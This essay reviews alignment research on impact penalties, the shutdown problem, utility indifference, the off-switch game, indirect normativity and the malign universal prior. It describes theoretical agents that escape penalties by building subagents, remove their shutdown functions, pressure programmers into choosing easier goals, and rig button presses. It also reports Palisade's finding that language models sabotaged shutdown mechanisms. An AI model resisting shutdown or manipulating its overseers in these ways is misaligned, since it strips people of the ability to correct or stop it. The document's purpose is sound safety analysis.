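In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of states. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that its reward ignored. With a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, the attainable-utility agent's side effects were 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's on the four tasks. It earned more reward than the ordinary agent on two tasks, about the same on one and less on another. An agent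 penalised simply for changing cells did less damage than the attainable-utility agent on two tasks, but usually earned nothing on the task where new cells appeared at random. With a large enough λ, the attainable-utility agent stopped moving.

The stepwise baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing at any moment, so the agent gets no penalty relative to that baseline for spilling coffee in the car.

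### Escape by building a second agent

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong argued that an agent could avoid such penalties by building another agent. In his example, a robot wants a blue button pressed and is penalized for any change in its own ability to reach a red one. If the red button is eight steps away and the discount is 0.9 per step, that ability is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. The robot builds a second robot, programmed to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. During those two turns, the first robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so its ability stays at 0.43 and it receives no penalty. After that, the first robot does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes, while the second robot acts freely.

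Comparing with a world in which the first robot had never acted restricts the second robot more, but the loophole remains because the penalty still measures only what the first robot could do. The second robot can therefore gain power that the first would have been penalized for gaining. The first robot can also exploit the loophole alone, by making itself unable to turn. It can then walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer turn to reach the button.

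Armstrong acknowledged in *In theory* (2020) that the part of his argument most open to criticism was the claim that an agent could build the second agent without incurring a penalty along the way. He had shown that this was possible in some cases, and reasoned that a superintelligent agent could do it in most, since nobody had proved it impossible. The lack of such a proof is weak support for "most", and his example has only one auxiliary goal. With many goals, the builder would have to keep its ability to pursue every one of them nearly unchanged.

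A rule against building agents would need a definition of an agent. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong warned that an imperfect definition could lead the AI to build something that falls outside it. His 2012 penalty was less vulnerable to this because it measured changes in the world, whoever made them, and was designed on the assumption that a disciple would do the work. Measuring abilities instead of changes in the world avoided his long list of measurements, but let the agent act through something whose abilities the penalty did not count. The stepwise baseline likewise removed the reason to break the rescued vase, but an agent that had already arranged for another to act incurred no penalty for doing nothing.

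Armstrong also left the choice of weight unresolved in 2013, assuming that the designers had chosen a suitable one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight, λ, as the agent runs and lets designers replace the Q values with other scores. Its method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is useful for mistakes that people can notice and recover from, but it still permits some bad outcomes, and a single takeover of the kind Armstrong considered would do permanent harm.

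## Switches that change an agent's goal

A mistake in an AI's goal would do less harm if people could switch the AI off or give it a better goal. An AI that maximises a fixed utility function U has a reason to stop them, because it will usually achieve less of U if it shuts down or pursues something else. Code that halts the machine at the press of a button does not help for long. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site about alignment, explains that an agent that can rewrite itself will remove this code, because keeping it lowers U.

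The shutdown problem is to design an agent that pursues one goal until someone presses a button, then switches to a second goal, such as shutting down safely. The agent must keep the button working and must not try to cause or prevent the press. This problem is a small part of corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair its safety measures or report that they have broken, and builds other agents only if they are corrigible too.

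### Armstrong's correction

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person first. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it would value being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. It would then have no reason to deal with the explosives. The designers would not need to understand the AI's goal or define "defection".

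Let *u* be the AI's utility function and X a random event, where X = 1 sets off the explosives and X = 0 does not. Let E be the set of all possible worlds that share one history up to X, split into E1, where X = 1, and E0, where X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the probability-weighted averages of *u* over each part. If the AI has just defected, and U(E0) = 80 and U(E1) = 5, it would give up a lot to make X = 0 more likely.

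Adding the same number *k* to every world in E1 raises the average there to U(E1) + *k* but leaves the AI's ranking of those worlds unchanged. The two averages are equal when *k* = U(E0) − U(E1), which is 75 here. The corrected function *v* is therefore

*v* = *u* − U(E1) + U(E0)

in the worlds where X = 1, and *v* = *u* everywhere else. If *p* is the probability that X = 1, the expected value of *v* across the group is 80*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80. Since *p* cancels out, the AI gains nothing by changing it.

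Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement for X, so that the AI could never be certain of the result beforehand. If it knew that X = 0 was impossible, calculating U(E0) would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an AI able to modify itself might keep the correction but undermine it, for example by valuing defection more highly in worlds where X never happens.

### Adding a second goal

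Armstrong's report makes one utility function indifferent to a detonation. It has no second goal for the AI to adopt. Arbital describes the report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, but the version it discusses is a later restatement with two goals. Let U_N be the normal goal and U_S the shutdown goal. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + θ after a press, where

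θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

and E stands for the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it loses by stopping. The second cancels whatever it expects to get from U_S, so that it has no reason to seek the press either.

Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, found the flaw in the second term. Because U_S is subtracted, anything that damages the shutdown goal raises θ. The numbers below are invented.

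| Agent's choice | U_N if no press | U_S after a press | θ | U_S + θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shutdown function | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Remove it | 11 | −1,000 | 1,011 | 11 |

Removing the function frees some resources, which raises the agent's value under the normal goal from 10 to 11. It ruins the shutdown goal, but θ fully compensates for that loss. The agent therefore gains 1 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it removes the function.

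Fixing θ at 5 from the start would prevent this, since removal would then score −1,000 + 5 = −995 after a press. But the balance would not last. If the agent won a lottery and its normal goal became worth 50, it would resist a press worth 10. If it had a setback and the normal goal fell to 2, it would want the button pressed. An agent that could not reach the button might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

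Soares and colleagues proved the objection formally. They set five requirements, which researchers still use in 2026: the agent shuts down after a press, does not prevent the press, does not cause it, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U_N. They proved that the corrected agent will not give up any U_N, however little, to keep its ability to shut down. In their example, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and makes no effort to have the machines respond to a shutdown command. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones and does nothing to ensure that they could land safely.

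The fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N until the button is pressed must neglect its shutdown function, because a maximiser of U_N would. Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, noted that a newer version of Armstrong's method avoided this failure but made the agent take bad gambles as if it held false beliefs.

### Managing the news

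Another approach gives the press a fixed weight, whatever its real probability. With a weight of 25%, the agent scores an action *a* by

0.75 × E[U_N | *a*, no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | *a*, press]

The weights stay the same however likely the press is, but the agent can still gain by choosing which outcomes lead to a press. Arbital gives the example of an agent that can buy a lottery ticket for 2, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000,000. An ordinary maximiser would not buy the ticket, because its average value is 1 − 2 = −1. This agent buys it and arranges to press its own button if the ticket loses. The ticket has then won in every world without a press, so the first term is 0.75 × 999,998, or about 750,000. The agent acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning, and almost certainly ends up shutting itself down.

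The θ correction has the same problem in a purer form, because the corrected agent chooses as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. If there is no press, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. Soares and colleagues compare this with what the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which someone acts to receive good signs instead of bringing about good results. If a corrected agent could not reach its button, it might plan to do something destructive after every disappointment so that people would press the button.

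Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested using the press's real probability as the weight and looking for an action that leaves this probability unchanged. Arbital shows that in a simpler version of their rule there may be no such action. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking Earth and the agent starts with a weight of 10% for the press. Its best plan is to press the button if the asteroid strikes, which makes the real probability of a press 99%. With that weight, the agent does better by pressing if the asteroid misses, but this lowers the probability to 1% and makes the first plan better again. Olah and Taylor's actual rule was meant to avoid this by having the agent reason as if nothing else in the world affects the press, so it would see no point in tying the press to the asteroid. According to Arbital, such an agent might still misbehave, because it ignores real connections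 between the press and other events and may therefore treat the actual world as almost impossible.

These failures have a common cause, which *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* illustrates with a small example. Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent may bet on the winner, but its designers want it indifferent to who wins. To place the bet, the agent must send a courier to one of the countries. The courier will probably persuade the king there to surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

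| Courier visits | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A sensible bettor choosing between two plans that give Northland the same chance of winning takes the one with the higher expected payoff, so it prefers the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. An agent that is indifferent to who wins takes a plan that pays more whichever country wins, so it prefers the third row to the second and the first to the fourth. An agent that met both conditions would have circular preferences, because it would prefer the second row to the first, the first to the fourth, the fourth to the third, and the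 third to the second.

Any solution to the shutdown problem must therefore violate one of the conditions in some situation, and the corrected agent violates the one about sensible bets. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, even if a press is very likely. One reader thought a corrigible agent ought to violate this condition anyway. If an AI could avoid a press either by working carefully or by releasing a virus that made everyone love it, an AI that met the condition would choose the virus whenever that option scored higher.

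In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth also tried to remove the incentive by changing how the agent reasons about cause and effect. He splits the agent into two parts, each with a veto. One maximises U_N and reasons as if the button will stay up. The other maximises U_S and reasons as if a press is certain. Neither has a reason to build an arm, because each assumes that nothing can affect the button. The second part vetoes successors that would refuse to shut down. Readers pointed out that the agent would lose money to anyone who knew that people's actions do affect the button, and that either part might try to disable the other. Wentworth was least confident that the agent would leave the button alone. The design also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working or to avoid killing its operators as a side effect.

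### Steering towards the easier goal

A button gives an agent one signal about what people want. An agent that learns its goal from evidence, like the one Dewey proposed in 2011, relies on many such signals and may have a reason to influence all of them. On LessWrong, Armstrong called this flaw the "cake or death" problem, after a comedy sketch.

Suppose that an AI thinks its proper goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or causing deaths, and that it will ask its programmer which is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as 1 under the corresponding goal. The AI will score 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 3 if the programmer says "death", so it has a reason to pressure the programmer into saying "death".

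The mistake is to judge each future by the goal the AI will have in it. The AI could instead treat its proper goal as a fact that only an honest answer would reveal. After forcing the programmer to say "death", it would still be only 50% sure that deaths were the goal, so causing three deaths would be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking honestly would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it would ask honestly. This repair requires the AI to have a correct account of which answers are honest.

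Armstrong also applied indifference to the problem. Adding 2 to the AI's score whenever it hears "cake" would make both answers equally attractive. But an AI that scores 3 either way has no reason to ask the question or to keep the programmer able to answer it, just as the corrected agent has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues hoped that uncertainty about people's goals would give a robot its own reason to accept being switched off. In their off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, letting them decide is worth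 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they will switch the robot off when the plan is bad.

The incentive depends on the person knowing something the robot does not. Suppose the robot is 99% sure the plan is good and expects the person to decide wrongly 5% of the time. Acting at once is now worth 9.8 and asking only 9.4, so the robot does not ask.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to this kind of approach in 2015. In their example, an AI has the goal of maximising people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. MIRI later called the general objection the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that needs information from people can refuse to shut down, collect all of that information, and then act on it.

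*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Suppose this outcome is worth 1 to the AI, and it has to choose between three colours. Guessing now is worth about 0.33. If it let people shut it down, they would use their favourite colour for other things, which might be worth 0.5. Finding out the colour and then making the paperclips is worth almost 1. The AI's uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to study people, but no reason to let them correct its belief that they want paperclips.

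In the same post, Russell replied that the example requires the AI to start out certain that people want paperclips, which a sensible prior would never allow. He added that if the AI's final goal differed from the true one by only 0.1%, people would still probably do far better than by their own efforts, and that if continuing to observe might do any harm, the AI would ask about that too. Yudkowsky answered that the AI does not have to be certain, because it stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, and it can foresee this point and defend itself in advance. He expected any learning rule that people can currently state to end up far from human values.

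They disagreed about whether the AI could finish learning with a seriously wrong goal. Mindermann and Armstrong's result supports Yudkowsky on one point, since no amount of observed behaviour can correct a false assumption about how people choose, but it does not show how large the resulting error would be. Yudkowsky's other point, that an AI gains nothing by obeying people once it has learned all it can from them, holds however large the error is. If the AI's goal is right, this does no harm, but the off-switch is also unnecessary.

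### Thornley's theorems

The MIRI results concern agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. He models an agent's possible lives as trajectories, sequences of states and actions that may end in shutdown.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The probability of a press might be 30%, 10% and 90%, respectively. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause it. Most of the conditions are mild, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.

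The second theorem shows that a useful agent will often have such a preference. Suppose that an agent discovers facts for people, and that both a short life and a long one can yield from 0 to 5 facts. There are then 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 5 facts and a long one with 3, it must therefore prefer that short life to a long one with 2. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

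The third theorem adds the assumption that the agent is patient. Suppose an agent would rather score 4 now and 7 later than 5 now and 5 later. If it also prefers "5 now, 5 later" to "5 now, then shutdown", it must prefer "4 now, 7 later" to "5 now, then shutdown", so it will give up 1 now to prevent the button press. If it prefers shutdown instead, a similar argument shows it will give up something now to cause the button press. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

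Designers who want to be sure that an agent leaves the button alone must make it break at least one of the conditions. Thornley notes that Armstrong's method breaks the condition that a preference between two options does not depend on which others are available. Thornley himself chose to break completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a gap between two options, in which case a small improvement to one need not make the agent prefer it, as it would if the agent were indifferent.

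### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which he abbreviates as POST. The fact-finding agent would prefer a long life with 5 facts to a long life with 4, but have no preference between any long life and any short one. He proved that an agent meeting POST and some further conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length of life is. He argues that such an agent would be useful and would not give anything up to change when it shuts down.

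*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises an objection to an earlier form of the idea. Suppose an agent expects a poor long life with a probability of 40%, a good long life with 20%, and shutdown with 40%. It could arrange a press in half the cases that would have led to a poor long life, and prevent the press and secure a good long life in half the cases that would have led to shutdown. The probabilities would then be 20% for a poor long life, 40% for a good one, and 40% for shutdown. Shutdown would be as likely as before and long lives would be better on average, but the agent would now decide when the press happens.

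Thornley replied in the comments that his agents would also follow a rule he calls timestep dominance, which means never picking an option that does worse given shutdown at one time and no better given shutdown at any other. Resisting shutdown takes time and energy, so he expects the rule to exclude it. The reply works against an agent that resists only to live longer. It is less convincing against the scheme in the objection, because that scheme improves the average long life and so does better than leaving the button alone in at least one respect. The scheme resembles the arm that presses the button on tails, and an agent that ignores the probability of each length seems susceptible to the same incentive.

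### Shutdown and language models

*Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reposts to LessWrong material that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The material describes how MIRI's workshops failed to find a good solution to this problem, and presents the failure as evidence that people will find it hard to correct advanced AI. Some commenters objected that the 2015 paper considered only agents that maximise expected utility, a description that may not fit people or language models well.

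Readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also disagreed about shutdown experiments. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, had reported that language models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The researcher Neel Nanda investigated and concluded that the models were mainly confused about which instruction took priority. A Palisade staff member replied that some models still interfered after explicit instructions about priority. Interference became more common when the shutdown instruction was moved from the user's message to the developer's, which should carry more authority. These results show that a model may fail to shut down when told to, but not that it calculated how much of its goal it would lose, as the theorems assume.

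Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only ultimate goal, so that it has no other goal to protect. He hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers correct its remaining flaws, but has said he does not know whether this tendency would be stronger than the pull towards self-protection. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms noted that essentially nobody had tested the proposal in practice.

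### Utility indifference reinvented

Another commenter on Raemon's post read the account of MIRI's workshops and came up with a solution after a few minutes' thought. A colleague pointed out that it resembled Armstrong's old papers, and the commenter agreed that it was utility indifference with a known adjustment.

In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10 to make up for the ten minutes he loses. His expected reward stays the same, so he has no reason to press the button himself or to keep Alice from pressing it.

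The adjustment is to calculate the payment at the moment of the press, from the conditions then. This removes the incentive to manage the news. In the coin example, the payment for a press after tails would be 0, because carrying on would also have been worth 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent gains nothing by tying the press to bad luck. The calculation has to include everything the agent knows. If Bob knew of a closed road and the formula left it out, he would gain from a press.

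The commenter said that this "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals at any moment, and wondered why the book treated it as unsolved. He also pointed out that Bob would not spend even a second preparing for the press. If a slightly slower route passed close to both the bridge and the cathedral, Bob would ignore it, because the payment would cover any delay.

The commenter saw this as just a further sign of Bob's indifference. An agent that does not prepare for a press behaves exactly as its normal goal requires until the press happens, which satisfies one of the five requirements. But critics had counted the same behaviour as a defect since before 2015. Suppose Bob's radio receiver slowed him down by a second. If the payment always kept his expected reward the same, it would also compensate him for being unable to hear the signal, so he would throw the receiver away.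 If the payment did not cover this, he would keep the receiver, but if he lost it by accident, he would then want to prevent the press.

The commenter's design solves the problem of an agent causing or preventing the press of the switch, provided that the agent cannot damage the switch and that the formula uses all the information the agent has. MIRI's version of the problem also required the agent to keep the switch working and to build it into its successors. The design gives the agent no reason to do either, so Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's objection still applies to that version.

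## Goals defined by what people would decide after long reflection

People need an off-switch because they may have given an AI the wrong goal. Some authors tried to avoid stating the goal themselves. Their AI would have to work out what people would choose if they could think for long enough, and then pursue that. Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

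Yudkowsky's 2004 version starts with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that a powerful AI's first goal should be to carry out humankind's volition. He describes this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured together. If Fred plans to kill a man out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan once he calmed down, the killing is not part of his volition.

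The AI acts only where many people's volitions agree. Agreement is more than a majority vote, because a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict, the AI asks a programmer or shuts down.

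Yudkowsky gave no procedure for any of this. He called the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "the dynamic" and described it as "something complicated". The AI would decide how far to trust the result using three quantities that he called ad hoc: spread (how unpredictable a volition is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person today). He gave no unit for the strength of a preference and no figure for how much agreement is enough. A LessWrong commenter later pointed out that if the AI requires too much agreement, a small minority who think death is good for people could prevent it from extending anyone's life, and if it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%. Yudkowsky's rule that "no" counts for more than "yes" helps the 1%, but it also makes it easier for a minority to block life extension.

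On SL4, Michael Roy Ames took the extrapolated volition to be data that the AI would use to find out what people want. Yudkowsky rejected this on 12 June 2004, writing that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human utility functions would alter people to make them easy to satisfy. Hibbard found the same error in his own work eight years later. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, so that it would have no score to raise by changing people. He added that he was not sure how to formally define the step from a human decision process to something an AI could follow.

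### Hibbard's critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard thought the theory was better than the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines because it had dropped the undefined terms he had complained about. He doubted that the extrapolation would settle on one answer, since a prediction covers many possible futures and people might want different things in each. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by having the AI stop. Hibbard asked what would then prevent someone else from building a different AI. This is a fair question about strategy, but it does not show a flaw in the goal.

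Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency for ridiculing the idea of an AI that recognises smiles while expecting his own AI to recognise screams. The two cases are less alike than Hibbard thought. Hibbard's 2001 machine was rewarded for the smile itself, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would treat a scream only as evidence about what people would decide. Even so, Yudkowsky's AI would need some way to distinguish people and their decisions from everything else in the world, and Yudkowsky had not supplied one.

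Hibbard's best question was what would motivate the AI while it was still working out its goal. A LessWrong reader made the problem more concrete in 2010, arguing that the AI is unsafe until it has human values but may have to scan everyone's brain to get them. Another reader answered that it could start with a rough guess, based on the web, conversations and psychology books, and improve the guess as it learned. The AI would then have to use that rough guess to decide how much harm was acceptable while learning more.

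### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

The reader posted the question under a short story by Dai that exposed another undefined term, "person". In the story, set in 2045, the Singularity Institute is a week away from extrapolating the volition of humankind, giving each person equal weight. Its rival, Dr. Evil, scans his own brain and stores a trillion copies as software. Identical copies compress to little more than the size of one, and he gives each a slightly different experience so that they count as separate people. The world's eight billion people would then have about 0.8% of the weight.

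Yudkowsky's theory does not simply count votes, but it does say that agreement becomes stronger as more people share it, so the number of copies matters. Readers proposed several repairs:

- The AI could group similar minds and give each group one share. This would also shrink ordinary majorities, so a tiny cult with unusual views might count for almost as much as a major political party.
- It could count only the people alive in some earlier year, such as 2000. Dai asked why the groups that had grown fastest before then deserved their larger share if Dr. Evil did not deserve his.
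- It could include every *possible* human mind. Somebody would then have to define "human", perhaps as any mind close enough to a prototype, and whoever chose the prototype could determine the result.

One reader argued that the problem lay in the universe, not the theory, because a trillion people who want something do matter more than eight billion who don't. Others expected Dr. Evil to become a better person under extrapolation, which is possible but not guaranteed. Dai suspected that adding up people's preferences was the wrong foundation, and he offered the story as evidence of that rather than to ask for a fix.

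### Christiano's program

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses indirect normativity as a utility function that rates each world by how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. In April 2012 Christiano tried to specify such a process exactly. His definition needs only one person, so it avoids the problem of counting people.

First, the designers record everything the person sees and hears, and everything the person does in response, for some period. Let *x*_1, *x*_2 and so on be the inputs, and *y*_1, *y*_2 and so on the outputs. Next, they define a program *q*\* that behaves as the person did:

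*q*\* = the shortest program that outputs *y_t* when given *x*_1, …, *x_t*, for every recorded step *t*

The proposal then describes an imaginary environment in which *q*\* has access to an extremely powerful computer. The simulated person can think, study, write programs and run copies of themselves for as long as they like. At the end they output a number, which is the AI's utility.

The definition doesn't take a plan or a world as input, so it may be unclear how the AI could affect the resulting number. The simulated person has enough computing power to reason about the real world, including the AI, and can make the number depend on what happens there. For each action, the AI estimates what the number would be if it took that action.

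The AI needs only an estimate of the program's output. Nobody has to run the program, which no real computer could do. A mathematician knows that the product of two huge even numbers is even without multiplying them, and an AI might work out in the same way that almost anyone, after long reflection, would give a low number to a world in which everyone had been poisoned. If the AI is unsure of the number, it can use the expected value, as it would for any other uncertain outcome.

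Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, doubted that his proposed goal was enough to keep a powerful AI under control. But he thought it was the first precise goal to meet what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning that it "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursues it without restrictions. When he announced the essay on LessWrong, at Slepnev's request, he told readers that they would not want to run an AI with this goal. Its advantage was its precision, which let people state their objections concretely.

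In a later LessWrong discussion, Christiano explained why he preferred simulated reflection to inferring a utility function from behaviour. If a committee has not yet reached a good compromise, its past decisions do not show what that compromise would be, but one can ask what the members would agree on if they kept talking. Another participant argued that people can test short-term predictions of behaviour against what someone does, but have no such test for a method that extracts values. This is a good reason to build on predictions, but it gives little support to the 2012 definition, which depends on predicting an immensely long period that nobody will observe.

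### What LessWrong readers objected to

One reader thought the plan was superficial because it handed the problem to a large number of simulated researchers on imaginary hardware. He compared it to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon where people would work on the problem. Another answered that the plan required no such hardware, since a weak AI could start with this goal and reason about it better as it improved. A third asked how intelligent the recorded person had to be, since a village fool would presumably fail and nobody could show that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

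The AI might also be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. Christiano hoped, though he was unsure, that if people could see roughly what the program would output, an equally intelligent AI could too, perhaps by realising that it could watch people or ask them. To learn about *q*\* by watching people, the AI has to work out that its goal came from a recording of a person. It also needs sensible starting beliefs about the world. If it began with the universal prior, it might conclude that it was living in a simulation whose owner had strange motives. Christiano expected a properly formulated version of updateless decision theory to deal with this, but no such version existed.

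Even an AI that understands the definition might need enormous computing power to estimate the number well. A reader warned that it "might eat the universe" to get that power, and another added that it might use up people's brains. Yudkowsky's theory has the same weakness, but here it is possible to say when it does harm. The goal protects people only from an AI that already understands them fairly well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI can get an expected utility of 0.8 with what it already knows, and is 95% sure that the simulated person would give 0 to any world in which the AI had consumed the Earth. Consuming the Earth is then worth at most 0.05, so the AI leaves it alone. If the AI knows so little about people that it can get only 0.4, and thinks the person is as likely as not to mind, then consuming the Earth could be worth up to 0.5, and it goes ahead.

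Another objection was that the AI could influence the simulated person. Its author thought this might count against indirect normativity as a whole. If the person's reasoning includes a model of the AI, the AI's decisions affect that reasoning, so the AI could behave in whatever way led the person to define an easy goal. This is the "cake or death" problem with an imaginary programmer in place of a real one. One reply was that the person should neither take input from the AI nor simulate it, just as they should not run any other dangerous program. Christiano pointed out that the person would eventually have to include the AI in their reasoning, since the number can guide the AI only if it depends on what the AI does.

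Readers then separated two kinds of influence. The AI is supposed to affect the final number, but it must not affect the people who decide how to calculate that number. This distinction is sound. Enforcing it is the simulated person's job, however, and they would have to think about how the AI would respond to different goals without being swayed by the answer. The discussion did not establish that a person could do this. (A LessWrong user announced a further objection in 2013 but kept the details private, as the replies to *An argument against indirect normativity* show.)

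### When the shortest program is not a model of the person

Christiano had found a more serious problem before he published the proposal. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) warned that the shortest description of someone's behaviour may not be a description of that person. If the laws of physics are simple, a program that simulates the entire universe and reads off what one person types could be shorter than a program that describes the person's brain. If a more powerful agent is simulating the person, it could control the result by interfering with what the person experiences.

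Both kinds of program can match the recording perfectly. They differ once *q*\* enters the imaginary environment and receives inputs that the real person never received. A program that models a brain will respond roughly as the person would, but a program that simulates a universe containing the person has no obvious way to accept those inputs. Its response depends on details that the recording doesn't constrain.

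In a 2016 blog post, Christiano extended the worry to the universal prior in general. He argued that the prior may be "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs could shape its predictions for their own purposes. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes the post and the long debate that followed.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, describes how simulated beings could manipulate the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules of one candidate, Conway's Game of Life, along with a suitable starting pattern and a way to read output from one of its cells. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple and that some programs in the prior therefore read data from their universe. If they want influence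 elsewhere, they can look for worlds where someone is about to use the prior for an important decision, simulate such a world, and write accurate predictions where a short program would read them. Once their predictions have been right for long enough to be trusted, they change an important one.

This could work because specifying which data to predict can add many bits to a program. A program that models our universe directly has to describe our physics and then pick out one keyboard from everything in the universe. The inhabitants of the other universe pick it out by reasoning about which decisions are important, and their reasoning follows from their physics without any extra code. Suppose the direct program needs 1,000 bits for physics and 400 to locate the keyboard, while the program for the other universe needs 1,300 bits in total. The prior then favours the second program by a factor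 of 2^100, and Christiano's 2012 definition, which takes only the shortest program, would select it.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Xu estimates that the inhabitants could focus on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, because they care only about places where people use a version of the prior that favours them. If only one decision in a thousand is important, they can narrow their focus by another factor of a thousand. Together these factors come to between a billion and a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits.

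### Replies to the argument

Some objections in Xu's post concern what the inhabitants could control. One is that the simplest way to read data from a universe is to start at the beginning, long before life has evolved. The reply is that the honest program also has to start late, when the recording begins, and that a short program can specify a very large number. Another objection is that the inhabitants might be unable to change a cell as fast as a simple program would read it. The reply is that they could compute their predictions first and broadcast them later, or use the simplest channel that they can control.

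In Xu's argument, a program whose predictions are accurate at first and deliberately false later need not be longer than one that only predicts well. Writing the lie into the program would make it longer, but the program contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe plan the lie.

Two other objections are harder to answer. Simulating other worlds takes computing power that the inhabitants could use for things they value directly. Xu replies that they could spread the computation over many worlds, but concedes that they would need more of it if the important decisions depended on precise historical details. Different groups might also push in different directions and cancel each other out. Xu suggests that a single simple universe could dominate, or that a hundred equally powerful groups could each try with a probability of 1%. The first suggestion depends on unknown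 numbers, and the second requires groups that cannot communicate to settle on the same scheme.

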